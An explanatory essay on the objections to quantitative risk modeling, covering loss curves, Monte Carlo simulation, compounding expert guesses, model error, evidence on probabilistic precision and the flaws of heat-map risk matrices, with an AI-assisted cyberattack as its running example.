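# Objections to quantitative risk modeling: false precision and unverifiable inputs

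## How a simulated loss curve is made from estimates

Quantitative risk modeling estimates how often a possible harm is likely to happen and how much damage it would do, then calculates from those estimates how likely losses of each size are. Nuclear engineers, flood engineers and insurers do this, and some cybersecurity specialists have done so since the 2000s. The result is usually a loss exceedance curve, a graph that shows the probability that a year's losses will exceed each amount. According to ISACA's *From Measurement to Management*, an article from an association of IT auditors, each curve covers one scenario and one period, typically a year. Losses can also be counted in deaths rather than money, as in some of the curves in TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, part of an engineering textbook.

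A company can base a loss curve for stolen laptops on its records of past thefts. Nobody has such records for a rare catastrophe, so most of the inputs are expert guesses, and people disagree sharply about how useful the resulting curve is.

Many organizations use a heat map instead of a curve. A heat map is a grid that sorts risks into colored cells by rated likelihood and impact. In the common format, described in Brown's *Moving beyond heat maps for better risk management*, both ratings run from 1 to 5, and managers use a risk's place on the grid to decide how much attention it deserves. Douglas Hubbard, who has written several books on measurement and risk, proposed replacing heat maps with simulation, partly because a likelihood rating of 4 doesn't specify a probability. According to Actica Consulting's *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, a set of slides on his cybersecurity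 book, his simplest version replaces the likelihood rating with a probability over a stated period, the impact rating with a monetary range, and the grid with a loss exceedance curve.

### Building one curve

The work starts with a scenario. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, a 2021 standard from a technology consortium, asks for a short story of loss that identifies who acts, what they damage and who bears the cost. Take this one: criminals misuse an AI company's model to carry out a large cyberattack. To keep things simple, assume at most one such attack a year, and count the damage to all its victims. (The Open Group would count only the losses of one named party. A curve for the AI company alone would leave out most of the harm.)

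An expert next estimates the probability of the attack and the size of the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the expert gives the attack a 5% probability in the coming year and says that, if it happens, the loss has a 90% interval of $10 million to $1 billion. This means the expert believes there is a 90% chance that the range contains the true value, a 5% chance that the value falls below it, and a 5% chance that the value falls above it. The standard uses a test from Hubbard to check whether the range reflects what the expert believes. The expert chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and winning $1,000 if a wheel painted 90% black stops on black. An expert who would rather spin the wheel has given too narrow a range.

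An expert who is reluctant to estimate the 5% directly can calculate it from estimates of its factors. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for doing this with cyber risk. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. Frequency depends on how often someone attacks and the probability that an attack succeeds, which the taxonomy calls vulnerability. In the example, one serious attempt every two years with a 10% chance of success would give the same 5%. An analyst can also derive the attack rate from how often attackers come into contact with the target and how likely they then are to act, or vulnerability from the attackers' capability and the strength of the defenses. Magnitude is the sum of direct losses, such as lost output and repair, and the losses that follow when customers, courts or regulators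 react. Under the standard, analysts should work at the highest level they can and split a factor only where they know more about its parts, though critics doubt that splitting improves the estimate.

Two numbers do not make a distribution, so the analyst has to choose a shape that fits them. The Open Group recommends the lognormal for losses with a "fat tail", meaning a small chance of a very large loss. A loss is lognormal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve; it can never fall below zero, and it stretches far to the right. With L for the bottom of the interval and U for the top, its two parameters are:

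mu = (ln L + ln U) / 2

sigma = (ln U − ln L) / 3.29

The 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the points that cut off 5% on each side of a bell curve. For bounds of $10 million and $1 billion, the formulas give a median loss of $100 million and a sigma of 1.40. The mean, exp(mu + sigma²/2), is about $266 million, much higher than the median, because a few very large losses raise it.

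The next step is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every uncertain input many times and collects the results into a distribution. For each simulated year, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.05, no attack happens and the year's loss is zero. Otherwise, the computer draws a loss from the lognormal distribution. In 100,000 simulated years, roughly 5,000 will contain an attack, about 250 will have a loss above $1 billion, and two or three will have a loss above $10 billion. If several attacks a year are possible, the program first draws the number of attacks, then draws a separate loss for each and adds them up. Security Decision Science's *Monte Carlo Primer* describes this loop as the core of virtually every engine for quantifying cyber risk.

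To get the curve, count the share of simulated years in which the loss exceeds each amount. With a single possible event there is also an exact formula, where p is the yearly probability of the attack and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z:

P(loss > x) = p × [1 − Φ((ln x − mu) / sigma)]

| Loss greater than | Chance if the attack happens | Chance in a given year |
|---|---|---|
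| $10 million | 95% | 4.75% |
| $100 million | 50% | 2.5% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 0.25% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.0025% |

Multiplying the mean loss by the 5% annual probability gives an average loss of about $13 million a year, which a manager might compare with the price of a safeguard. This average is not a forecast for any particular year, since nineteen years in twenty would have no loss.

### What the simulation adds to the estimates

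The formula gives the whole curve without random draws, so it is easy to see where the numbers come from. The 0.25% for a loss above $1 billion is the expert's 5% probability for the attack multiplied by the expert's 5% probability for a loss above the top of the range. If the expert had said 10% for the attack, every figure in the last column would have doubled. The calculation adds no new evidence about criminals, models or defenses to the expert's estimates.

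The bottom row matters most to anyone worried about catastrophes, but it is less well supported, because the expert said nothing about losses above $10 billion. The expert's interval leaves a one-in-twenty chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion, but the expert didn't estimate by how much. The figure for $10 billion comes from a modeling convention, the lognormal shape, which makes a loss above $10 billion a hundred times rarer than one above $1 billion. If, past $1 billion, losses ten times as large were only ten times as rare, the curve would fit the same 90% interval, but the yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion would be 0.025%, ten times the figure in the table.

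Simulating more years does reduce one kind of error, the random variation from sampling. Security Decision Science shows this with a lognormal distribution whose true mean is about 163,000. A hundred draws gave an average of about 62,000, a thousand gave 150,000 and ten thousand gave 167,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. In the running example, 10,000 simulated years would contain about 25 losses above $1 billion, give or take 5. Ten million would contain about 25,000, give or take 160, and the estimate would settle at 0.250%. The third decimal would be reliable as a description of the model, but it wouldn't reflect how well the expert knows the world.

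People who use these methods mostly admit that the results are only as good as the inputs. The Open Group tells analysts that results cannot be more precise than the inputs and should carry no more significant digits than the least precise input. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* accepts the technique "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, wrote that without a considerable body of data, the methods usually produce results only if the analyst is willing to substitute assumptions.

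Simulation is useful when many inputs interact and no simple formula exists, because it works out what a set of estimates jointly implies. The Security Decision Science primer gives the example of a company that expects 0.6 security incidents a year and buys software that halves the rate. In the simulation, the loss that only one year in ten exceeds fell by about two thirds, from roughly $159,000 to $54,500, which is more than the halving one might expect. This result is informative, but it depends on the estimates and on the basic model's unstated assumption that the number of incidents is unrelated to their size. A single criminal campaign could increase both.

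### Chance and lack of knowledge

The curve also combines two kinds of uncertainty that call for different responses. The first is chance variation, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. Even someone who knew that the yearly probability was 5% could not say whether the attack would come this year. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which arises here because nobody knows that the probability is 5%. The Open Group separates the two by whether research could help, since further work may uncover some unknowns but cannot make a strictly unpredictable outcome predictable.

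Two experts might both estimate 5%. One has good grounds for that figure. The other thinks the true figure is either 1% or 9%, has no idea which, and so gives the average. The simulation above produces the same curve from both answers, with 0.25% at $1 billion. But the second expert believes that the chance of such a loss is either 0.05% or 0.45%, a ninefold difference, and that finding out which would be well worth some effort.

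Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft can separate chance from ignorance by running one simulation inside another. An outer loop draws a value for each poorly known quantity, such as the 5%, and an inner loop simulates chance events with those values held fixed. Each set of values produces its own curve, and the spread between the curves shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. A single curve would hide that spread, but someone still has to estimate how likely the 1% and the 9% are, and for rare events that estimate is another guess.

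### The objections, and the main reply

In August 2007 Richard Bejtlich, a network security specialist, criticized FAIR in two blog posts that cover most of the later dispute. The first, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR*, works through an example from the paper that introduced the method, in which a bank executive has left a password on a sticky note and the threat is the cleaning crew. The paper rates the likely frequency of misuse "low" and the cleaners' capability "medium". Bejtlich asks why the capability isn't "low" too. He counts five such guesses behind the final rating and concludes: "How can a framework that relies on arbitrary inputs produce non-arbitrary output?" Part of this criticism is dated, because that paper used verbal ratings and the current standard calls for ranges and a documented source for each estimate. But a range can be as arbitrary as a rating, and it looks more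 scientific. The charge of spurious precision is that a reader who sees 0.25% on a chart will assume somebody measured it.

Bejtlich also asked whether anyone had tested FAIR's results against those of other methods. Estimates of rare losses are hard to test even if someone tries. If a loss above $1 billion has a 0.25% chance of happening each year, it should occur about once in 400 years, so twenty years without one would be unsurprising whether the estimate was right or ten times too high.

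An expert who has just heard a figure tends to give an estimate close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An analyst may also want a particular answer. Bejtlich's TaoSecurity post *More Thoughts on FAIR* describes people who enter assumptions, look at the result and then change the inputs until they get the output they wanted, which nothing in the arithmetic prevents.

Hubbard's books, from *How to Measure Anything* (2007) and *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009) onward, contain the best-known reply. Hubbard accepts that the inputs are mostly judgment. In *Improving the Model*, a chapter in the second edition of the 2009 book, he says that most estimates in his basic method will rely on calibrated experts, people whose stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. But he argues that the alternatives rely on judgment too. A manager who colors one cell of a heat map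 red and another yellow, or who pays for one safeguard before another, has already acted on some view of how likely and how bad each risk is. Writing that view down as a probability and a range requires no more data than the heat map did, and it lets other people check, challenge and improve it. Security Decision Science argues that false precision is worst in a single figure, such as an "expected annual loss" of $2.4 million that becomes a budget line, whereas a curve at least shows the spread of possible losses.

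According to INFORMS (2016), an operations research society, Hubbard and his co-author Richard Seiersen complain that many decision-makers choose methods that raise their confidence without improving their performance. Critics of simulation make the same complaint about simulation. Hubbard's remedy, according to a review in IEEE's *The Failure of Risk Management*, is always to compare a model with observed results, but there are very few of these for rare catastrophes.

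In the comments on Bejtlich's second post, one reader asked why anybody serious would enter arbitrary numbers instead of their best guesses, which would produce the best estimate their knowledge allowed. John Rodenbiker, an information systems auditor, answered that the industry knew too little for its best guesses to be distinguishable from arbitrary numbers. His answer depends on how much particular experts know, so it could easily be true of one threat and false of another.

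## How rough guesses come to look like measurements

An honest guess that is better than nothing can still produce a misleading curve. The expert in the running example knows that the 5% is rough, but someone who sees only the finished curve may not. The charge of false precision covers several problems, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Multiplying guesses

Suppose the analyst reaches the 0.25% by multiplying five inputs: the number of criminal groups interested in such an attack, how often each group tries, the chance that the AI model helps instead of refusing, the chance that an attempt gets past the defenses, and the chance that the damage then exceeds $1 billion. The expert's 90% interval for each input runs from a third of the best guess to three times that guess.

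How unsure the expert should be about the product depends on whether the errors are related. If an overestimate of one input says nothing about the others, some errors will cancel. If they all go the same way, none will. For lognormal errors there is a simple formula, where n is the number of inputs, k is the factor by which each is uncertain, and r is the correlation between any two errors (on the log scale), from 0 for unrelated to 1 for errors that always move together:

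combined factor = k^√(n + n(n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | Combined uncertainty | 90% interval around 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 12 | 0.02% to 3% |
| 0.5 | factor of 70 | 0.004% to 18% |
| 1 | factor of 243 | 0.001% to 61% |

Many analysts get the result in the first row by default. Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, points out that the simplest form of Monte Carlo simulation usually assumes independent inputs, and that the amount of information going in and coming out can obscure such assumptions. An analyst who never considers correlation therefore reports an interval about twenty times tighter at each end than the one in the last row.

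It is sometimes reasonable to assume that inputs are independent. Poulter gives the example of a child who swallows contaminated soil. Regulators used to multiply a high figure for the contamination by a high figure for the amount eaten, although the children who eat the most soil are unlikely to eat only the most contaminated soil. In one New Jersey assessment of chloroform, cautious values for three inputs gave a risk of 8.3 in a million, while the 95th percentile of a simulation was 0.95 in a million. The simulation corrected an error, because the inputs described different things that varied for different reasons.

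For an AI-assisted attack, all five inputs above depend partly on how capable the model is, so an expert who underrates the model will probably also underrate the criminals' interest, persistence and success. This makes it much harder to defend the assumption that errors in the guesses are independent, and anyone who models AI misuse has to decide what to assume instead.

In his first TaoSecurity post, Bejtlich asked FAIR's supporters whether breaking a large problem into smaller ones, each solved by a guess, solves the large one more accurately. The same arithmetic gives a partial answer. Five guesses that are each good to within a factor of 3 give a product that is good to within a factor of 12 if their errors are independent. Splitting then helps only if a direct guess would have been worse than that, as it might well be for a quantity that nobody has any feel for. But an expert who can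 already put the yearly chance of an attack between 1% and 15% would lose accuracy by splitting the estimate into five such guesses.

Splitting is easier to justify when somebody can measure some of the parts. If measurement removed the uncertainty from three of the five inputs, the combined factor would fall from 12 to just under 5. Alex Hutton, a security analyst who uses FAIR, recommends something similar in *Richard Bejtlich's Quantum State*, a reply to Bejtlich. He suggests estimating the frequency of attacks from monitoring logs and having a company's defenders test how much force its controls can withstand. An AI company could likewise test how often its model refuses, but it can't test how many criminals will want to try.

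### Tiny probabilities and enormous costs

Even a product of only two inputs can be nearly arbitrary if one is tiny and the other is huge. *Security ROI*, a 2008 essay by the security writer Schneier, makes this argument about the average yearly loss, which security specialists call annualized loss expectancy. Schneier accepts the method where good data exist. If a shop has a 10% chance each year of a robbery that would cost $10,000, preventing it is worth $1,000 a year, and a camera that cuts the chance to 6% is worth $400 a year.

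Schneier then takes a company that expects an embarrassing security failure to cost $20 million and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year. The method justifies spending $2,000 a year. If the finance chief thinks the cost would be only $10 million, the budget halves, and nobody can prove him wrong. If a vendor finds a web page giving odds of 1 in 1,000, the method justifies a product costing ten times as much. For a deadly explosion at a chlorine plant, Schneier allows costs to the company from $100 million to $10 billion and odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Depending on which figures it uses, the plant can justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year. In an interview for ZDNet's *Security expert*, he described the calculation as "multiplying zero by infinity".

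The running example is sensitive in the same way. Suppose the expert raises the top of the loss range from $1 billion to $3 billion and changes nothing else. The average yearly loss rises from about $13 million to about $39 million, so a $25 million safeguard goes from wasteful to worthwhile. It is hard to imagine what evidence would let an expert choose between those two limits today.

This is a strong argument against presenting a single figure as the right budget, but a weaker one against doing the calculation at all. The chlorine plant's range is enormous, but it would still rule out a safeguard costing $1 million a year, at least for an owner who counted only the company's losses and not the neighbors'. Schneier himself says the method isn't useless. He advises buyers to put their own numbers into a vendor's framework and treat the result as a general guide.

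### When the model itself is wrong

Ranges for the inputs do not allow for a mistake in the reasoning that connects them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely disasters this omission can matter more than everything the calculation includes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

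A risk calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the argument behind the calculation (A) is sound. A calculation might put this at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher.

In the running example, the lognormal model gives a yearly probability of 0.0025% for a loss above $10 billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that the yearly probability of such a loss is 1% if it is. The second term of the formula is then 0.01%, which brings the total to about 0.0125%. Four fifths of that total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The same correction has little effect on the probability of smaller, more likely losses. If the yearly probability of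 a loss above $100 million were 10% when the model is wrong, the total would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.6%.

To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received the scrutiny that top journals get. Only serious and visible errors lead to retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and transcription. The model itself can also be wrong. American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Given this record, a 1% chance of error seems too low for a lognormal tail that an analyst adopted by convention.

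Their closest case to a modern risk assessment concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. One safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing somewhere. The risk from such a failure would exceed the official figure unless the chance of disaster, given the failure, was below about one in 1.5 million. After the machine had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected bound was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

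One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true in general, but reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. Another objection is that by this reasoning no action would be allowed, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper, saying that even a reader who is 90% sure the paper is wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

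A more serious difficulty is that the correction uses two more guesses, and Ord and colleagues admit that P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate. Someone who trusted the running example's model more, and put both guesses at 0.1% instead of 1%, would add only 0.0001 percentage points to the modeled 0.0025% and could ignore the correction. So the formula can't establish the true probability of a $10 billion loss, but it does show what a person must believe to accept 0.0025% without correction. Independent calculations that reach the same answer by different methods can make that belief more reasonable, as can review by critics assigned to find flaws.

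Estimates in particle physics have gone much lower than this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human reasoning is reliable enough to justify treating a figure that small as the probability of the event itself.

### How readers respond to numbers

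Critics of false precision also claim that readers will trust a number more than they should. People in intelligence work have long believed this. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, warned that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist", and the US National Intelligence Council defended its verbal estimates in 2007 on similar grounds.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) wrote in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that they knew of no earlier study that had tested the belief directly. They derived three predictions from it: readers given a probability in figures might become more willing to support a risky action, react more strongly in whichever direction the figure points, or see less need to gather more information. They registered the predictions in advance and ran survey experiments with 407 national security professionals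 and 3,017 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Readers given numbers were instead less willing to support the proposed actions and more open to collecting further information. The researchers conclude that their findings "roundly contradict" the idea that numbers create an illusion of rigor.

That is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, but other versions could still be right. The experiments compared numbers with words, and a graph built from 100,000 simulated years may impress people more than a bare percentage does. Readers who hold back from an action may still think an analyst who gives figures is more competent than one who doesn't. Holding back also isn't always the cautious choice, since the proposed action might be an expensive safeguard.

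When the participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. This matters for loss curves, because their inputs come from people asked to estimate probabilities. Brief training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

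Estimates given in words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable.

### What rounding does to a forecast

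If the exact figures in expert forecasts carried no information, rounding them would not make the forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date, had clear answers by the end of the tournament.

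The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories that match common verbal expressions, moved every forecast to the middle of its category and scored it again. Splitting the scale in two corresponds to saying only that something is likely or unlikely, and splitting it in three corresponds to low, medium and high. The table gives the average increase in error.

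| Forecasters | Seven categories, official US ranges of 2015 | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year. Rounding increased their errors by such large percentages partly because those errors were small to start with. But even untrained people working alone lost accuracy when the researchers rounded their answers, so their numbers contained information that they would have lost by saying "likely". Education and skill with numbers were weak predictors of who could make fine distinctions. Teamwork and an hour of training in probability both helped.

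This answers the claim that subjective probabilities are meaningless, but it also shows how little precision the forecasts supported. For most people, seven well-defined categories did almost as well as exact figures. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven, each roughly nine percentage points wide, though the method was conservative and may have missed an ability to make finer distinctions. These results provide no evidence that an expert can tell a 5% chance from a 6% chance.

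In his reply to Bejtlich, Hutton says that risk analysis should aim at accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, and that he uses numbers to produce deliberately imprecise scatterplots. He would probably be content with an interval of $10 million to $1 billion, which is very imprecise but may be quite accurate. His defense works only if the decision-maker sees that range as well as the curve.

### From ten-week forecasts to rare catastrophes

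The tournament's forecasts were very different from the estimates in the bottom row of a loss table. People made them an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot be used to describe forecasts about events several years away. The benefit of precision held up across the shorter and longer horizons within the tournament, but even the longer ones were short by the standards of catastrophic risk.

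The results for low probabilities are less encouraging. In the lowest of the seven equal categories, from 0 to 14%, rounding raised the average error by 3.4% for forecasters as a whole but lowered the median error by 0.5%. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both figures, the median by 7.5%. Many people's very low estimates were evidently too low, and moving them up toward 7% did no harm. But rounding superforecasters' estimates in this category raised their average error by 86%, so some people can make useful distinctions near zero, at least about events a few weeks away.

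The Brier score is poorly suited to testing whether those distinctions hold for very small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 400, a forecaster who says 1 in 4,000 scores worse on average than one who says 1 in 400 by only about five millionths of a point. That tenfold error would hardly show up in tournament scores, yet it could change whether a safeguard seems worth buying.

Using words instead of numbers does not solve the problem either. The 5% chance of an attack, the 0.25% chance of a loss above $1 billion and the 0.0025% chance of a loss above $10 billion all fall into the lowest of the seven equal categories. Rounding the 0.0025% chance to the middle of that category would exaggerate it almost 3,000 times. People making decisions about catastrophes need to distinguish between one in 20 and one in 40,000, and the tournament does not show whether experts can do so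 reliably.

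## What ranking risks without numbers already assumes

Someone who doubts that experts can tell one in 400 from one in 40,000 may prefer not to give probabilities at all. Hubbard's reply is that this person still has to decide what to spend money on. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company with a limited budget has to fund some safeguards before others.
2. If it wants to prevent as much harm as it can, its order of spending reflects a view about which safeguard prevents more.
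3. How much harm a safeguard prevents depends partly on how likely the harm is, so the order of spending includes a view about likelihood.
4. Other people can check and correct a stated view more easily than an unstated one.

C: The company should therefore state its probabilities, however rough they are.

Suppose a company faces two risks. Risk A has a 20% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. Risk B would cost $5 billion, and the managers decline to say how likely it is, but they fund a safeguard against B first. Assume that the same money would cut either risk by the same share, and that the managers care only about the average yearly loss. For A, that average is 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. Putting B first makes sense only if its average is at least as high, so with p for the yearly probability of B,

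p × $5 billion ≥ $2 million

p ≥ 0.04%

The managers who refused to give a number have acted as if B happens at least once in 2,500 years. The threshold changes if one safeguard works better than the other. If the money would cut A by half but B by only a twentieth, p would have to be at least 0.4%.

Thresholds like this can settle a choice even when nobody knows the probability well. The AI-assisted attack in the running example has a mean loss of about $266 million, so it should rank above A if its yearly probability is above roughly 0.75%. An expert who thinks the true probability is either 1% or 9% can rank the attack first without knowing which is right, if the mean loss is about right.

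Many specialists give ratings freely and object only to numbers. *Calibrated Estimates*, a chapter in Hubbard and Seiersen's book on cybersecurity, describes experts who readily call a likelihood "medium" or "2" and then wonder how anyone could give it a probability. Jones, the creator of FAIR, points out in *The Quality of Qualitative Risk Measurement (Continued)* that a high, medium and low scale for losses is a quantitative scale divided into categories. Marambio Catán (2019) complains in *The First Steps of Quantitative Risk Management* that people who reject quantitative analysis for lack of data usually don't explain how a qualitative analysis does better with less.

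### How a heat map can reverse two risks

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined how well the colors of a risk matrix, or heat map, match a ranking by expected loss, which is probability times impact. By his account, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Many pairs get the same color, and others are ranked in the wrong order.

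For example, Marambio Catán uses a grid in which probabilities are low up to 30%, medium up to 70% and high above that. Losses are low up to $10,000, medium up to $20,000 and high up to $30,000. Suppose a manager colors every cell with at least one low rating green, the cell with two high ratings red, and the rest yellow.

| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss | Color | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
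| C | 90% (high) | $9,000 (low) | Green | $8,100 |
| D | 35% (medium) | $11,000 (medium) | Yellow | $3,850 |

A manager who goes by color will deal with D first, although C costs more than twice as much on average.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a management blog, explains why no coloring can avoid such errors. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downward across the grid, because a lower probability offsets a higher impact. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so these curves always cut through cells instead of following their borders. Cox therefore asked only for a few modest properties. Every red risk should have a higher expected loss than every green one. A small increase in probability and impact should not move a risk straight from green to red. Risks with equal expected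 losses should share a color, at least at the red and green extremes. Only one three-color scheme for a three-by-three grid has all these properties. It is the one in the example above, which still puts C and D in the wrong order.

Many grids in use are worse. A review in JPT, an oil industry magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had colored their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox that uses a grid from a US military standard. The grid would arguably rate a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour as medium and a leak of 10 pounds once a week as high, even though the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week.

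Reversals are most common when the more severe risks are less probable, as catastrophes usually are compared with everyday losses. Cox showed this with a four-cell grid. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high, and the two add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has one high rating, so it counts as medium, and its expected loss is 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales counts as low, yet its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager who used the grid to decide which of the two was larger would do worse than by choosing at random.

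Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer (correlation −0.81), but the matrix colors put none of the real infections in the wrong order. The researchers got a reversal only after generating extra cases from a curve fitted to the data. Their green category, however, contained risks that differed a thousandfold. They concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them.

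These results are stronger evidence against heat maps than for simulation. Cox's examples assume that somebody knows the true probabilities and losses, as an engineer might with a fuel leak. If a probability is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten, a manager who multiplies guesses can also rank risks in the wrong order, and without data nobody can say which method fails more often. Munteanu (2017) argues in *Running the risk IT* that annualized loss expectancy is a qualitative method because its probabilities are subjective and open to bias. Defenders of quantitative modeling can mostly agree, since even a subjective probability distinguishes risks that a grid would put in the same cell.

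### What people understand by "very unlikely"

Careful wording doesn't keep numbers out of a decision either, because readers supply their own. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged between about 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

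Kent responded with a table that matched phrases to odds. He dropped his first version, which had 11 levels, because analysts' evidence did not justify such fine distinctions, and his second had five. One colleague accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision", so the objection is at least as old as the practice of attaching numbers to intelligence estimates. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases.

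The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a table like Kent's, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and asked what probability the authors had intended. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, even though about half of them could open the panel's table with a click. Among those who saw a numerical range printed next to the phrase, the median was 17%.

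People misread "very unlikely" by more than they misread "very likely", and *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) found in the same data that negative wording made people's judgments worse. This matters for writing about catastrophes, because most of them are unlikely in any given year. The general pattern seems to hold well beyond one American campus. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, in which every national sample read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant.

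An expert who writes "very unlikely" to avoid false precision may leave one reader thinking of 5% and another of 33%. This supports the claim that a stated view is easier to check than an unstated one. But the remedy that worked in these experiments was a range printed beside the phrase, and the 2009 paper recommends making that range as wide or narrow as the evidence allows. The experiments don't show that a full probability curve would have served readers better.

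### How much a ranking reveals

The managers put B ahead of A, so they have treated p as at least 0.04%. That choice is equally consistent with a p of 0.05% or 50%. If they also fund protection against a 20% chance of losing $500 million before protection against B, they have treated p as at most 2%. The two choices together still leave a fiftyfold range for p, and an observer learns nothing from them about losses of other sizes.

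Even the lower limit holds only if the managers care only about the average loss. A $5 billion loss might bankrupt the company. If the managers count it as ten times its dollar amount for that reason, they could sensibly rank B first at any probability above 0.004%. Someone who sees only their ranking can't tell whether they think B is more likely or are more concerned about the harm it would do.

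A richer set of choices can separate these. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person whose preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, including artificial bets, the person prefers one or is indifferent. The preferences must also be transitive, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Finally, they must obey what Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same result in some circumstance, that result makes no difference to the choice between them. Savage proved that, given a few more technical conditions, such a person acts as if they assign exactly one probability to each event and maximize expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is.

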